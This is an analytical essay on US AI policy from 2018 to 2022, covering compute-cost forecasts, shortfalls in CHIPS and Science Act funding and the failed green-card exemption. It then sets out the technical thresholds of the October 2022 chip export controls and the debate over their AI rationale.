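Lohn and Musser thought that GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train. Using AI chips one or two generations old would have raised that tenfold to $46 million, which a government could still have afforded in 2020. With outdated, ordinary processors, Khan's range would put the cost between $460 million and $46 billion. Losing AI chips altogether would therefore hurt China much more than falling one or two generations behind, and the harm from denial would increase as training runs grew.

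The CSET analysts also disagreed with blanket export controls. Buchanan warned that controls might have diminishing returns, because Chinese chipmakers would grow faster without Western competition. He thought limits on chipmaking equipment were the most promising approach, since China was less likely to develop that equipment itself. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2020 paper by Carrick Flynn, raised the same danger of import substitution, in which a country replaces foreign goods with its own.

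Khan's 2019 plan was to withhold chipmaking machines from China so that it would stay dependent on imported chips. The United States could threaten to cut off those chips only while China was still buying them. If it withheld the chips too, it would lose that leverage and give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The controls of October 2022 went further than Khan's plan by covering both the chips and the machines.

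He also listed risks to the allies. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, earned 30 percent of its revenue in China, and ASML earned 15 percent. Toolmakers might move operations to countries without controls, as satellite companies had done, and China might retaliate. Khan estimated in 2020 that a concerted effort could keep China from producing up-to-date AI chips for at least a decade, though this would not necessarily keep the United States ahead in AI for as long.

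### The forecast of a slowdown

All of this made chips more valuable as long as developers kept using many times more of them. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) questioned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* whether growth at that speed could last. In January 2022, nine months before the new export controls, Lohn and Musser argued in detail in a CSET paper that it could not.

One projection used the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 for one petaflop/s-day, and assumed that the trend of 2012 to 2018 would continue. Under those assumptions, training the largest model would soon cost more than some of history's most expensive scientific projects.

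| Date on the old trend | Training one model would cost as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's economy (about $450 billion) |
| June 2026 | The whole annual output of the United States |

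Cheaper chips would move the last date only to May 2027, even if the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years, which was faster than the recent pace. The supply of chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI processor in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser also pointed out that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. A single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 graphics processors. As models grew, data traffic between chips caused congestion, and experts disagreed about how much further developers could spread the work across more chips.

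They were right about the trend in training compute, which had probably broken already. When OpenAI released GPT-3, the trend pointed to a model trained with about 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than five times what GPT-3 used. By the end of 2021, it pointed to over a million. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the largest version of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, used only about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. That is about 29,000 petaflop/s-days, less than 3 percent of the trend's level at the end of 2021.

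From this, Lohn and Musser concluded that policy should shift towards talent, because further progress would depend on better algorithms and on managing huge clusters of chips, both of which required skilled people. They recommended more AI education, more H-1B visas for AI researchers and a greater effort to attract immigrants, much as the commission had.

This conclusion is less well supported than the forecast. Growth can slow a great deal and still be very fast. CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* puts growth in demand for AI computing power since 2020 at about fivefold a year, roughly half the old rate. High prices and short supply are also reasons to expect that a country without access to chips would suffer. Lohn and Musser were advising the government on how to promote AI at home, and the government could train more researchers and restrict exports at the same time.

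Several advocates of computing power were already in office when their advice arrived. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, all formerly of CSET, had joined the White House. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing Wired, names all three among the people behind the key work on the October 2022 export controls.

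## The CHIPS and Science Act and the September 2022 change of doctrine

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 funded chip factories and set targets for research spending, which Congress later missed by a wide margin. It left out a provision to make green cards easier for foreign scientists to get. Five weeks later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States would no longer settle for a fixed lead over China in advanced chips. Advisers had long presented people, research and chips as parts of one programme, but from that autumn chip policy moved much faster than policy on people or research.

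### What Congress paid for and what it only authorised

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on 9 August 2022, appropriated money for chips but mostly only authorised funding for research. An authorisation sets up a programme and recommends a budget, but the agency cannot spend anything until Congress also passes an appropriation, which it usually does one year at a time.

*Compromise Version of COMPETES Act Set for Final Votes* (Ambrose, 2022) breaks down the bill's $52 billion for chips. Companies building factories in the United States would get $39 billion, Commerce Department research programmes $11 billion and the Defense Department $2 billion. A tax credit for investment in chipmaking would cost about $22 billion more over five years. The Act itself appropriated the $52 billion, so chipmakers did not have to wait for Congress to vote on it again each year.

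Most supporters of the chip money worried that too much of the world's chip production was in Asia, and some hoped for new factories in states such as Texas and Ohio, according to AIP's *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*. Most were not thinking about AI. Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the Act was "a supply chain policy" and not one focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and that one could support it without believing in very powerful AI. He credited Chhabra and Khan, who also worked on the export controls, for their work on the Act, but the votes in Congress are weak evidence of how much lawmakers valued computing power for AI.

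The Act set funding targets for research. The largest were for the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose annual budget would roughly double to $18.9 billion by 2027. Joel Widder, a long-time advocate for the foundation, put the five-year total at $81 billion, including $20 billion for a new technology directorate (Widder (2026), in *IMHO*). The Act also authorised $4 billion over five years for fellowships, traineeships and scholarships in key technologies, including AI. That is a little more than half of what the commission had wanted for its new education act.

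The table compares these targets with the funding that followed, in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The 2026 appropriation comes from *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science societies.

| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF | White House request | Appropriated |
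|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Over the four years, Congress authorised about $62 billion and provided about $37 billion, or three-fifths of that amount. For 2027, the last year the Act covers, Senate appropriators have proposed $8.8 billion, less than half the target (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

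The 2023 figure includes about $1 billion from a supplementary bill, which appropriators could not repeat in 2024. Spending caps in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 then held budgets down, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. The programmes closest to the commission's aims received a smaller share of their authorised funding than the foundation as a whole. In 2024 the technology directorate received $618 million of an authorised $3.35 billion, and science education received less than half of its authorised $2.5 billion.

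The shortfall was predictable. A 2002 law had authorised $9.8 billion for the foundation in 2007, but Congress provided only $5.9 billion. Congress also missed the targets set by two later laws. Science organisations knew this history, and in 2022 they asked for a mandatory "down payment" of $10 billion for the research agencies, but didn't get it. Chip companies had more leverage because they could warn Congress that they would build their factories in countries that already offered subsidies.

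### How the green-card exemption fell out

The House had passed its version of the competition bill on 4 February 2022 by 222 votes to 210, with one Republican in favour. Section 80303 of the House bill would have exempted people with STEM doctorates, and some with master's degrees, from the annual limits on green cards. The Senate's bill had no such provision.

Those limits were a serious obstacle for foreign scientists. With employment-based green cards capped at 140,000 a year, more than 1.4 million applications were pending in 2021, Gilmer and Kreighbaum reported in *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim*. The law firm Akin Gump estimated in *Will Immigration Provisions in the COMPETES Act Survive Conference Negotiations?* that a STEM PhD with a job offer could wait five to ten years. Yet only 3,000 to 5,000 people with STEM doctorates applied for permanent residence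 each year, or 2 to 4 percent of the cap, not counting their families or people with master's degrees.

When negotiators from the two chambers first met in May, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, said he would oppose all the House's immigration provisions. He called them "partisan" and "completely unrelated to countering China", according to Roll Call's *Congress mulls immigration’s role in China competition strategy* (2022). More than four dozen former national security officials had written to Congress that month to argue the opposite. They said China had not come close to matching America's appeal to foreign scientists, but that America could lose this advantage through delays in its immigration system.

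Grassley's claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. The Wire China's *Congress China and the Plan to Compete* (2022) reported CSET's estimate that the new chip factories might need 3,500 highly skilled foreign-born workers. Among other opponents, the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns for less immigration, wanted Congress to train more Americans instead, and many Republicans refused to change any immigration law without tougher border security.

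The fullest account of the negotiations, from the law firm Norris McLaughlin, relies partly on unnamed congressional sources. It attributes the defeat of the PhD exemption to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, who appointed Grassley to the negotiating committee and so gave him an effective veto over immigration provisions. Senate Democrats offered Grassley several versions of the exemption, but he rejected them all, and no group of Republican senators stepped in to save it. The Biden administration, businesses and universities had wanted at least that part of the House bill to survive.

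Supporters also tried to add the exemption to the annual defence bill, but failed in the Democratic-controlled House. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the exemption would cost $1 billion over ten years. Supporters proposed a $7,500 fee to cover this, but the House's tax-writing committee objected that the fee was a tax, which House rules did not allow in that bill. In July the House Rules Committee ruled the amendment out of order.

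By then the wider talks had stalled, and Senate leaders were considering a bill containing little except chip subsidies. A group of senators persuaded them to restore the research provisions because the negotiators had already agreed on those, though they had never agreed on immigration. The Senate passed the package on 27 July by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour (Akin Gump's *Senate Passes Chips-Plus Package, House Passage Imminent* (2022)).

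### Sullivan's four pillars

On 16 September 2022 Sullivan spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. The White House text of the speech lists four pillars of technology strategy: investing in research and industry, nurturing top STEM talent, protecting American technology, and working with allies. The commission had listed almost the same four pillars, but with talent first.

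Sullivan still described talent in the commission's terms. China was training more scientists, he said, but America's ability to attract and keep the best from around the world was an advantage "that's ours to lose". He pointed to steps the administration had taken without Congress, such as new guidance under which accomplished people with advanced degrees in critical STEM fields could apply for a green card without an American employer to sponsor them. The guidance made it easier to apply, but only Congress could raise the limits that caused the backlog. Sullivan said more was necessary and offered to work with Congress on it. His research plans also depended on lawmakers. After praising the increase in the CHIPS and Science Act, he added, "And now we just need Congress to appropriate that funding."

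He did not need such help with the third pillar, and he spoke about it more firmly. The government had followed a "sliding scale", under which it only had to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips, which hold data.

His stated reason was that these chips were "foundational", meaning that many other technologies depended on them. He did not mention AI in this passage, though earlier he had grouped it with microelectronics and quantum computing as one of three families of important technologies, the other two being biotechnology and clean energy. A listener could have taken the new doctrine as a general policy on chips, and he did not rank computing power above talent anywhere in the speech.

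Sullivan also gave export controls a new purpose. The United States and its allies had restricted technology sales to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and he said Russia was now using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that controls could not only prevent harm but also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. Russia's experience is an imperfect guide to China, though, because China had its own chip industry and was a major customer of the American and allied firms that the controls would affect.

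### A relative lead and a maximal lead

A sliding scale raises the limit on what a rival may buy whenever the leader advances. The commission's goal of staying at least two generations ahead also set a fixed distance, but as a minimum. One way to seek a larger lead is to keep the limit fixed. In the table's invented example, the leader starts with generation 10 and the rival can get advanced chips only by buying them.

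| | Leader's best chip | Rival's best under a sliding scale | Lead | Rival's best under a fixed limit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Two generations later | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Four generations later | 14 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

If each generation takes two or three years, the rival under the fixed limit would be 12 to 18 years behind by the last row. In practice, the rival would try to make better chips itself, so a government that wants the largest possible lead also has to restrict chipmaking machines.

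The change matters for AI because, as Lohn and Musser's estimates for GPT-3 implied, a lead of one or two generations may not stop a determined government from training a large model. A growing lead makes training more expensive for that government each year. But pursuing such a lead means giving up the leverage that Khan had hoped to keep by letting China go on buying American chips.

"As large as possible" also sets no limit. Under a sliding scale, officials can judge when a sale is acceptable, whereas under the new doctrine they can justify almost any further restriction unless its drawbacks are too great. Sullivan discussed those drawbacks in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*. He feared that China would retaliate against a complete cut-off, and he wanted to keep allies and American companies on his side. He also wanted to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, an approach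 the administration called "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few things. Buchanan favoured a more aggressive policy but accepted that Sullivan had to balance concerns that Buchanan did not. The doctrine was therefore less absolute in practice than it sounded, even in the rule that followed three weeks after the speech.

### Executive power or a belief in chips

The simplest explanation for the shift is institutional. Providing more green cards and research money required Congress to act, while BIS could restrict chips by issuing a rule under the 2018 export control law. On this view, officials still believed talent was important but focused on chips because they could restrict them without new legislation.

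Much of the record is consistent with this explanation. The administration supported the PhD exemption and eased visa rules on its own authority. Its April 2022 request to Congress for Ukraine aid included a draft provision to give Russian scientists and engineers quick access to green cards, but Congress passed the aid without that provision.

The timing fits less well. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and a few others began pressing for chip controls when they reached the White House in 2021. The House had not yet passed the green-card exemption, so its defeat in 2022 cannot have turned them towards chips. The legal power already existed under the 2018 law, but for four years no administration used it to keep advanced AI chips from China as a whole. Officials needed more than a year to get agencies to agree on using it, a process Buchanan called "a slog".

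The White House shares responsibility with Congress for the research shortfall. It requested $4.3 billion less than the authorised amount for NSF in 2024 and $6.5 billion less in 2025. The spending caps partly excuse the 2025 request, but the White House made its 2024 request before Congress passed them.

The rival explanation is that officials thought chips mattered more than talent. Buchanan's account supports it, since he describes a small group with firm convictions about computing power and a national security adviser who let them act on those convictions. But he was defending his own policy three years later, and the group could have valued talent just as highly. When ChinaTalk asked Sullivan which issues he had chosen to drive personally, he named industrial policy, including chips, along with technology and export controls, China, and relations with allies, but not immigration. That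 omission may reflect his priorities, or only that immigration was mainly the job of other officials.

Officials chose this use of an old power, and began when they did, more because they believed in the importance of chips than because executive power was limited. Those limits better explain why they achieved nothing on the same scale for scientists and research.

Moments when both policies faced the same obstacle could help separate the two motives. The chip subsidies and the PhD exemption both needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats gave up the exemption to pass the subsidies. This doesn't necessarily show that they valued the exemption less, because they might have lost both if they had held out. Records of what the White House offered Grassley would be better evidence. A serious concession would show that it valued the exemption highly, while no offer would suggest that it did not.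 Visa proposals from 2021 and 2022 would be useful evidence from inside the executive branch. If staff drafted bold proposals and government lawyers stopped them, that would support the institutional explanation. If nobody drafted any while a team worked for more than a year on chips, officials probably did think that chips mattered more.

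## The October 2022 export controls

Three weeks after Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips, BIS released a rule intended to secure that lead. The rule, published as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted China's access to AI chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, and limited what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called it the most expansive export control action in decades.

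### From plan to rule

The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls. It found that as early as the presidential transition, Biden's staff had instructions to start work on limiting chipmaking equipment. They later extended the plan to AI chips. This sequence fits the papers Buchanan and Khan published before they joined the government, in which they favored limits on equipment over limits on chips.

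Biden approved the controls by early 2022 and urged his staff to keep them narrow, telling them, for example, to "use a scalpel". Japan and the Netherlands, whose toolmakers could replace American suppliers, were slow to agree to controls of their own. Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

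In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. One former official said the exercises created an "enabling environment" for the controls but did not cause them. Biden had approved the plan months earlier, which supports this account.

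The plan also influenced policy on Russia. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States should not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was going to use it against China. The United States applied the rule to Russia two months later. Sullivan's September speech in turn drew lessons from the Russian sanctions.

By October the allies had still not agreed, and the administration went ahead alone. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, described this as "a down payment" that would show the allies America was willing to bear some of the cost. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow.

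### The chip threshold

The rule required a licence to sell China any chip that met two tests at once:

operations per second (in trillions) × bit length ≥ 4,800

transfer rate to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes scores roughly comparable across formats. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, the same as one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). If a chip can work in several formats, its highest score counts, based on the best speed its maker advertises.

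Nvidia advertises two speeds for the A100. The higher one applies to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip saves work by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the lower, "dense" speed. Nvidia's A100 data sheet lists the following dense speeds, which are used to calculate the scores.

| Type of arithmetic | Bit length | Trillion operations per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High precision, ordinary units | 64 | 9.7 | 621 |
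| High precision, matrix units | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| Single precision | 32 | 19.5 | 624 |
| Half precision, matrix units | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| Integers, matrix units | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |

The A100 therefore exceeded the processing limit by 4 percent. Its links to other Nvidia chips run at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for data transfer, and its connection to the host computer adds another 64. The previous model, the V100, stayed below the limit. Its links ran at only 300 gigabytes a second, according to a comparison by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), an American government supercomputing centre. The limits BIS set only just covered the A100, which Nvidia had been selling since 2020.

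The scores are also evidence of what the drafters wanted to restrict. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions generally use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over many steps. The A100 scores only 1,248 with 64-bit numbers. To reach 4,800, a chip would need to do 75 trillion 64-bit operations a second, almost four times the A100's best speed. The A100 needed a licence only because of its speed with short numbers, which are most useful for AI. If the drafters had mainly wanted to restrict weapons simulation, they could have set the chip limit in 64-bit arithmetic, as they did for supercomputers.

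The transfer test also makes sense for AI, because large models have to be spread across many chips. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters occupy about 350 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, while an A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model takes at least five of the larger chips, and training it takes many more, which must constantly exchange results. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that October, Gregory Allen concluded that the White House was targeting chips that work together in data centres. China could still buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles.

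### The A800

Nvidia soon had a chip that China could buy. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported on 8 November that Chinese computer sellers were advertising the A800. The chip was the first reported attempt by an American company to make an advanced processor for China that complied with the new rules. Reuters cited a Chinese distributor's specifications that gave the A800 a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. The other main specifications were the same or almost the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

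The A800 kept the A100's processing score of 4,992, but its transfer rate was below the threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. Under the new limits, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. The rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach the transfer threshold, but Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to do so. Nvidia put the A800 into production in the third quarter, so it had probably begun work on the chip before BIS published the rule in October.

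The A800's slower links were a modest handicap. They carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100, so sending the same data takes 1.5 times as long. If a group of A100s spends a tenth of its time waiting for data from other chips, the same job takes about 5 percent longer on A800s. If the A100s spend three-tenths of their time waiting, it takes 15 percent longer. A Chinese developer could make up for either delay by buying a few more chips.

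Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the drafters would have adopted in 2022 the performance density test that BIS introduced a year later. In his account, the rule allowed the A800 because the drafters made a mistake in the technical limits, not as a concession to Nvidia.

### Supercomputers and GPT-3

BIS also restricted sales of many less powerful chips and computers if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. That space fits 400 computer racks of the example size BIS gave.

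Although BIS expressed this limit in the arithmetic of weapons simulation, a machine that reached it would also be good at training AI. Using the A100's best 64-bit speed, the number of chips needed is:

100,000 trillion ÷ 19.5 trillion ≈ 5,130 chips

Each chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so together they can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations:

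3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 196,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

In practice, chips are idle much of the time. If they run at a third of their top speed, as Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed, training GPT-3 takes just under seven days. If only the A100's ordinary 64-bit units are counted, a supercomputer would need about 10,300 chips, which could train GPT-3 in about three and a half days at the same fraction of their top speed.

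By October 2022, GPT-3 was more than two years old, and the leading models had grown. Google's PaLM needed about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so training it on the smaller of these two clusters would have taken nearly eight weeks, which was still practical for a large company or a government.

But a cluster just under the supercomputer limit would be almost as useful as one that exceeded it. With 5,000 A800s, a company would have 97.5 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and could train a model of GPT-3's size in about a week, plus any delay from the A800's slower links between chips. The company might also avoid the limit by spreading its machines out, because on a literal reading the rule would not cover a bigger cluster if no space of 41,600 cubic feet held 100 petaflops. That density is equivalent to about 13 A100s per rack. The limit therefore restricted how much computing power a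 Chinese company could concentrate in one place more than how much it could own.

### Reaching chips made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only shipments from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore wrote a new foreign direct product rule for China-bound chips that exceeded the limits. It applied to nearly every advanced chip factory in the world, since they all depended on American technology.

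The Trump administration had used the same method against Huawei. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), McGuire said the earlier restrictions denied one company all chips, while the new rule meant that "the whole country can't get certain types of chips".

The rule also applied to designs leaving China. A Chinese company that used American software to design an AI chip above the limits needed an American licence to send the production technology to a factory in Taiwan. BIS justified this by citing cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting China's military. Allen noted that Chinese designers could still have their chips made in China, but factories there were much less advanced.

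A separate foreign direct product rule covered parts for supercomputers. BIS also tightened the rules for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, extending American controls to more of the foreign-made goods they might buy. The 28 included the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres, and companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls* (Kannan and Rizvi, 2022) reports that licence applications involving 23 of them would face a presumption of denial.

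Past failures help explain why BIS restricted sales to a whole country. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best server processors to the National University of Defense Technology. According to Allen, the university kept building leading supercomputers with banned Intel chips obtained through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to give the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, also made it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Allen read the new rule as an admission that the only practical way to stop military sales was to stop all sales.

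Allen warned that Chinese companies could still get around the controls by buying the chips for data centres in countries such as India and then smuggling some of them into China.

### Chipmaking equipment and licences

If China could not buy the best AI chips, it would try to make them. BIS therefore put certain machines that deposit thin layers of metal on silicon under a new licence requirement for China. It also restricted the sale of any item under American export law, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help develop or produce chips at an advanced Chinese factory. A factory counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

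| Type of chip | Limit |
|---|---|
| Logic chips | 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or any non-planar (three-dimensional) transistor design |
| DRAM, for short-term memory | 18 nanometres and below |
| NAND, for long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

These limits affected factories that China already had. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. Allen concluded that the United States now wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level, not just stay two generations ahead. He expected the loss of spare parts and technical support to be especially damaging, though Chinese firms had prepared by buying far more equipment than they needed at the time.

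BIS also restricted the parts Chinese companies would need to build their own chipmaking machines. But it did not use the foreign direct product rule to ban foreign-made equipment in general, so restrictions on Dutch and Japanese machines depended largely on negotiations with those governments. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a blanket ban would have been the more aggressive option. He would also have liked to restrict high-bandwidth memory earlier.

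Officials would review licence applications for almost all these sales with a presumption of denial. The main exception was chipmaking equipment for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries. BIS would judge those applications case by case. BIS also gave foreign companies until April 2023 to keep assembling and testing advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere. It expected the rule to bring in about 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the new limits on chips and computers.

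### Engineers in America and in China

New controls on chip technology usually also restrict "deemed exports", which include sharing the technology with Chinese engineers in the US, but BIS exempted deemed exports from the new China licence requirements for both chips and chipmaking equipment. A Chinese engineer on a temporary visa could keep helping to design Nvidia's best chips in California, even though Nvidia needed a licence to sell those chips in China. Older restrictions on technology still applied.

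BIS did not explain the exemption in the rule's introduction. The exemption spared American chip companies a staffing problem and avoided undermining the commission's plan to recruit talent from China. BIS was also lenient in a separate, lighter control on less powerful chips, which applied to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Under this control, foreign engineers could keep working with technology they already had lawful access to, and needed a licence only for anything beyond it.

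From 12 October, nine days before the chip limits took effect, "US persons" needed a licence to supply or service equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, or to help others supply it. The term covers companies, citizens and permanent residents. The rule applied even to foreign equipment outside American export law, so an American engineer needed a licence to repair a Japanese machine at SMIC's 14-nanometre factory.

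A green card exempted an engineer who was a Chinese national from the deemed-export rules when working in California, but it made the same engineer subject to the limits on Americans when working in Shanghai.

This part of the rule made it harder for China to get the skills it lacked. Khan had identified know-how as a main obstacle to building chipmaking machines, and Allen noted that toolmakers' staff often work in customers' factories, giving advice and fixing faults. Without them, machines China had already bought might stop working. Skilled people therefore still mattered to American strategy in October 2022, but here the government used the rule to keep their help from China, not to attract more of them to the United States.

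### The reasons BIS gave

BIS said China was using advanced computing to improve its military decision-making, planning and logistics, and its autonomous systems for radar, jamming, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. It said China was also using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons. The rule quoted a 2021 assessment by American intelligence agencies that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

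BIS also cited surveillance as a reason for the controls, saying that China was using AI to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their rights. CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) observed that national security had prompted the rule but that human rights were "not an afterthought". Several of the 28 listed organisations sold facial recognition or other surveillance technology.

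BIS also noted China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. AI appears throughout BIS's stated reasons for the rule, but as a tool for particular military and police tasks. The rule does not mention language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The law explains some of this emphasis on weapons. The 2018 export control act lets BIS restrict Americans' work abroad when it relates to nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons or foreign military intelligence. To stop American engineers from servicing Chinese factories, BIS had to argue that the chips could contribute to such weapons. It said military-civil fusion made it too hard for engineers to know where the chips would go, so they would need a licence even when they could not tell.

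The law did not require the same argument for the chips themselves. As Kannan and Rizvi pointed out, the act also lists preserving American leadership in science and technology among the purposes of export controls. BIS could have justified the chip limits as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, but it cited military uses and human rights instead. Those reasons were easier to defend at the time, because ChatGPT had not been released and few people outside the leading AI companies expected general-purpose models to become very powerful.

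### How analysts read it in 2022

Outside experts saw at once that the rule was about AI. Allen wrote that the administration evidently believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI". He expected the administration to keep the performance limits fixed, so that China would fall further behind as chips improved. He read the rule as putting Sullivan's doctrine of a growing lead into practice.

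CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), by Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, similarly attributed BIS's restrictions on leading graphics processors to the chips' role in AI, particularly in deep learning, the method behind the AI boom. Three years earlier, Rasser had led the CNAS study that called for more visas and research money. Wolf, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, was a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. Rasser and Wolf found some flaws in the rule but thought its scope, scale and timing were right. They considered it imperative that the Netherlands and Japan also restrict chipmaking equipment.

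These readings are useful because the analysts published them within about two months of the rule, and Allen's appeared before ChatGPT was released. They support later claims that AI was central to the policy, but neither Allen's account nor the CNAS extract describes a plan by the administration to win a race to AGI.

### What the drafters said later

Buchanan spoke to ChinaTalk in late 2025, when AI companies were spending heavily on computing power. He said that between 2018 and 2020 he had become convinced that AI would matter in international affairs and that "computing power was the fulcrum". He denied that the chip controls depended on AGI, saying that officials had justified them by citing nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses "before even considering really powerful AI systems".

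In 2026, McGuire gave a more ambitious account, saying the administration had worked from a theory that the scaling laws would hold and AI would improve very quickly as developers used more computing power. Some colleagues were completely convinced. McGuire thought he had probably been among those who saw it as "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". Both groups agreed on the policy because they expected it to be worthwhile "no matter what".

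That last claim is stronger than the policy needed. Suppose there is a probability p that more computing power keeps making AI much better. Let B be the benefit of the controls if it does, b their benefit if it does not, and C their cost in lost sales, Chinese retaliation and faster Chinese self-reliance. The controls are worthwhile on average if:

pB + (1 − p)b > C

The controls would be worthwhile whatever happens only if b alone exceeded C. Buchanan uses nuclear weapons and code-breaking to argue that it does. But a weapons laboratory could build a supercomputer above the limit with about 5,000 A100s, and China's military researchers had already obtained banned processors through shell companies. A country-wide ban would hurt commercial AI developers, who need many more chips, much more than it would hurt those laboratories. The case for the ban therefore depended mainly on AI becoming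 very powerful, though officials did not need to be certain that it would.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, goes further. He told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. He argued that China's army would get the computing power it needed anyway. Ball was discussing the sale of weaker chips in 2025 and had not helped write the 2022 rule. It is plausible that the army could get a few thousand chips despite the controls, but this does not show that the drafters were insincere. They may have believed that powerful commercial AI would soon be militarily important, in which case commercial and military competition were hard to separate.

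The drafters' writing from before they took office supports some of their later testimony. Buchanan had already advised policymakers in a 2020 essay to pay more attention to computing power, so he did not invent that conviction in hindsight. His statement to ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist" is harder to reconcile with the essay's caution about export controls. He may have been referring only to his time in government.

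The earlier record gives McGuire's account less support. He had led research at the AI commission, whose 2021 report would have let American companies keep selling their best AI chips to China. He may have disagreed with the commissioners or changed his mind in the White House, but the report does not show that a strong belief in scaling already guided the policy.

McGuire's account shows how the rule's military reasons could fit with a belief in much more capable AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a very powerful model could make logistical decisions in war, outperform battlefield commanders and pilot autonomous systems. In 2022, BIS had listed military logistics, decision-making and autonomous systems as separate applications, whereas McGuire saw them as uses of one general technology.

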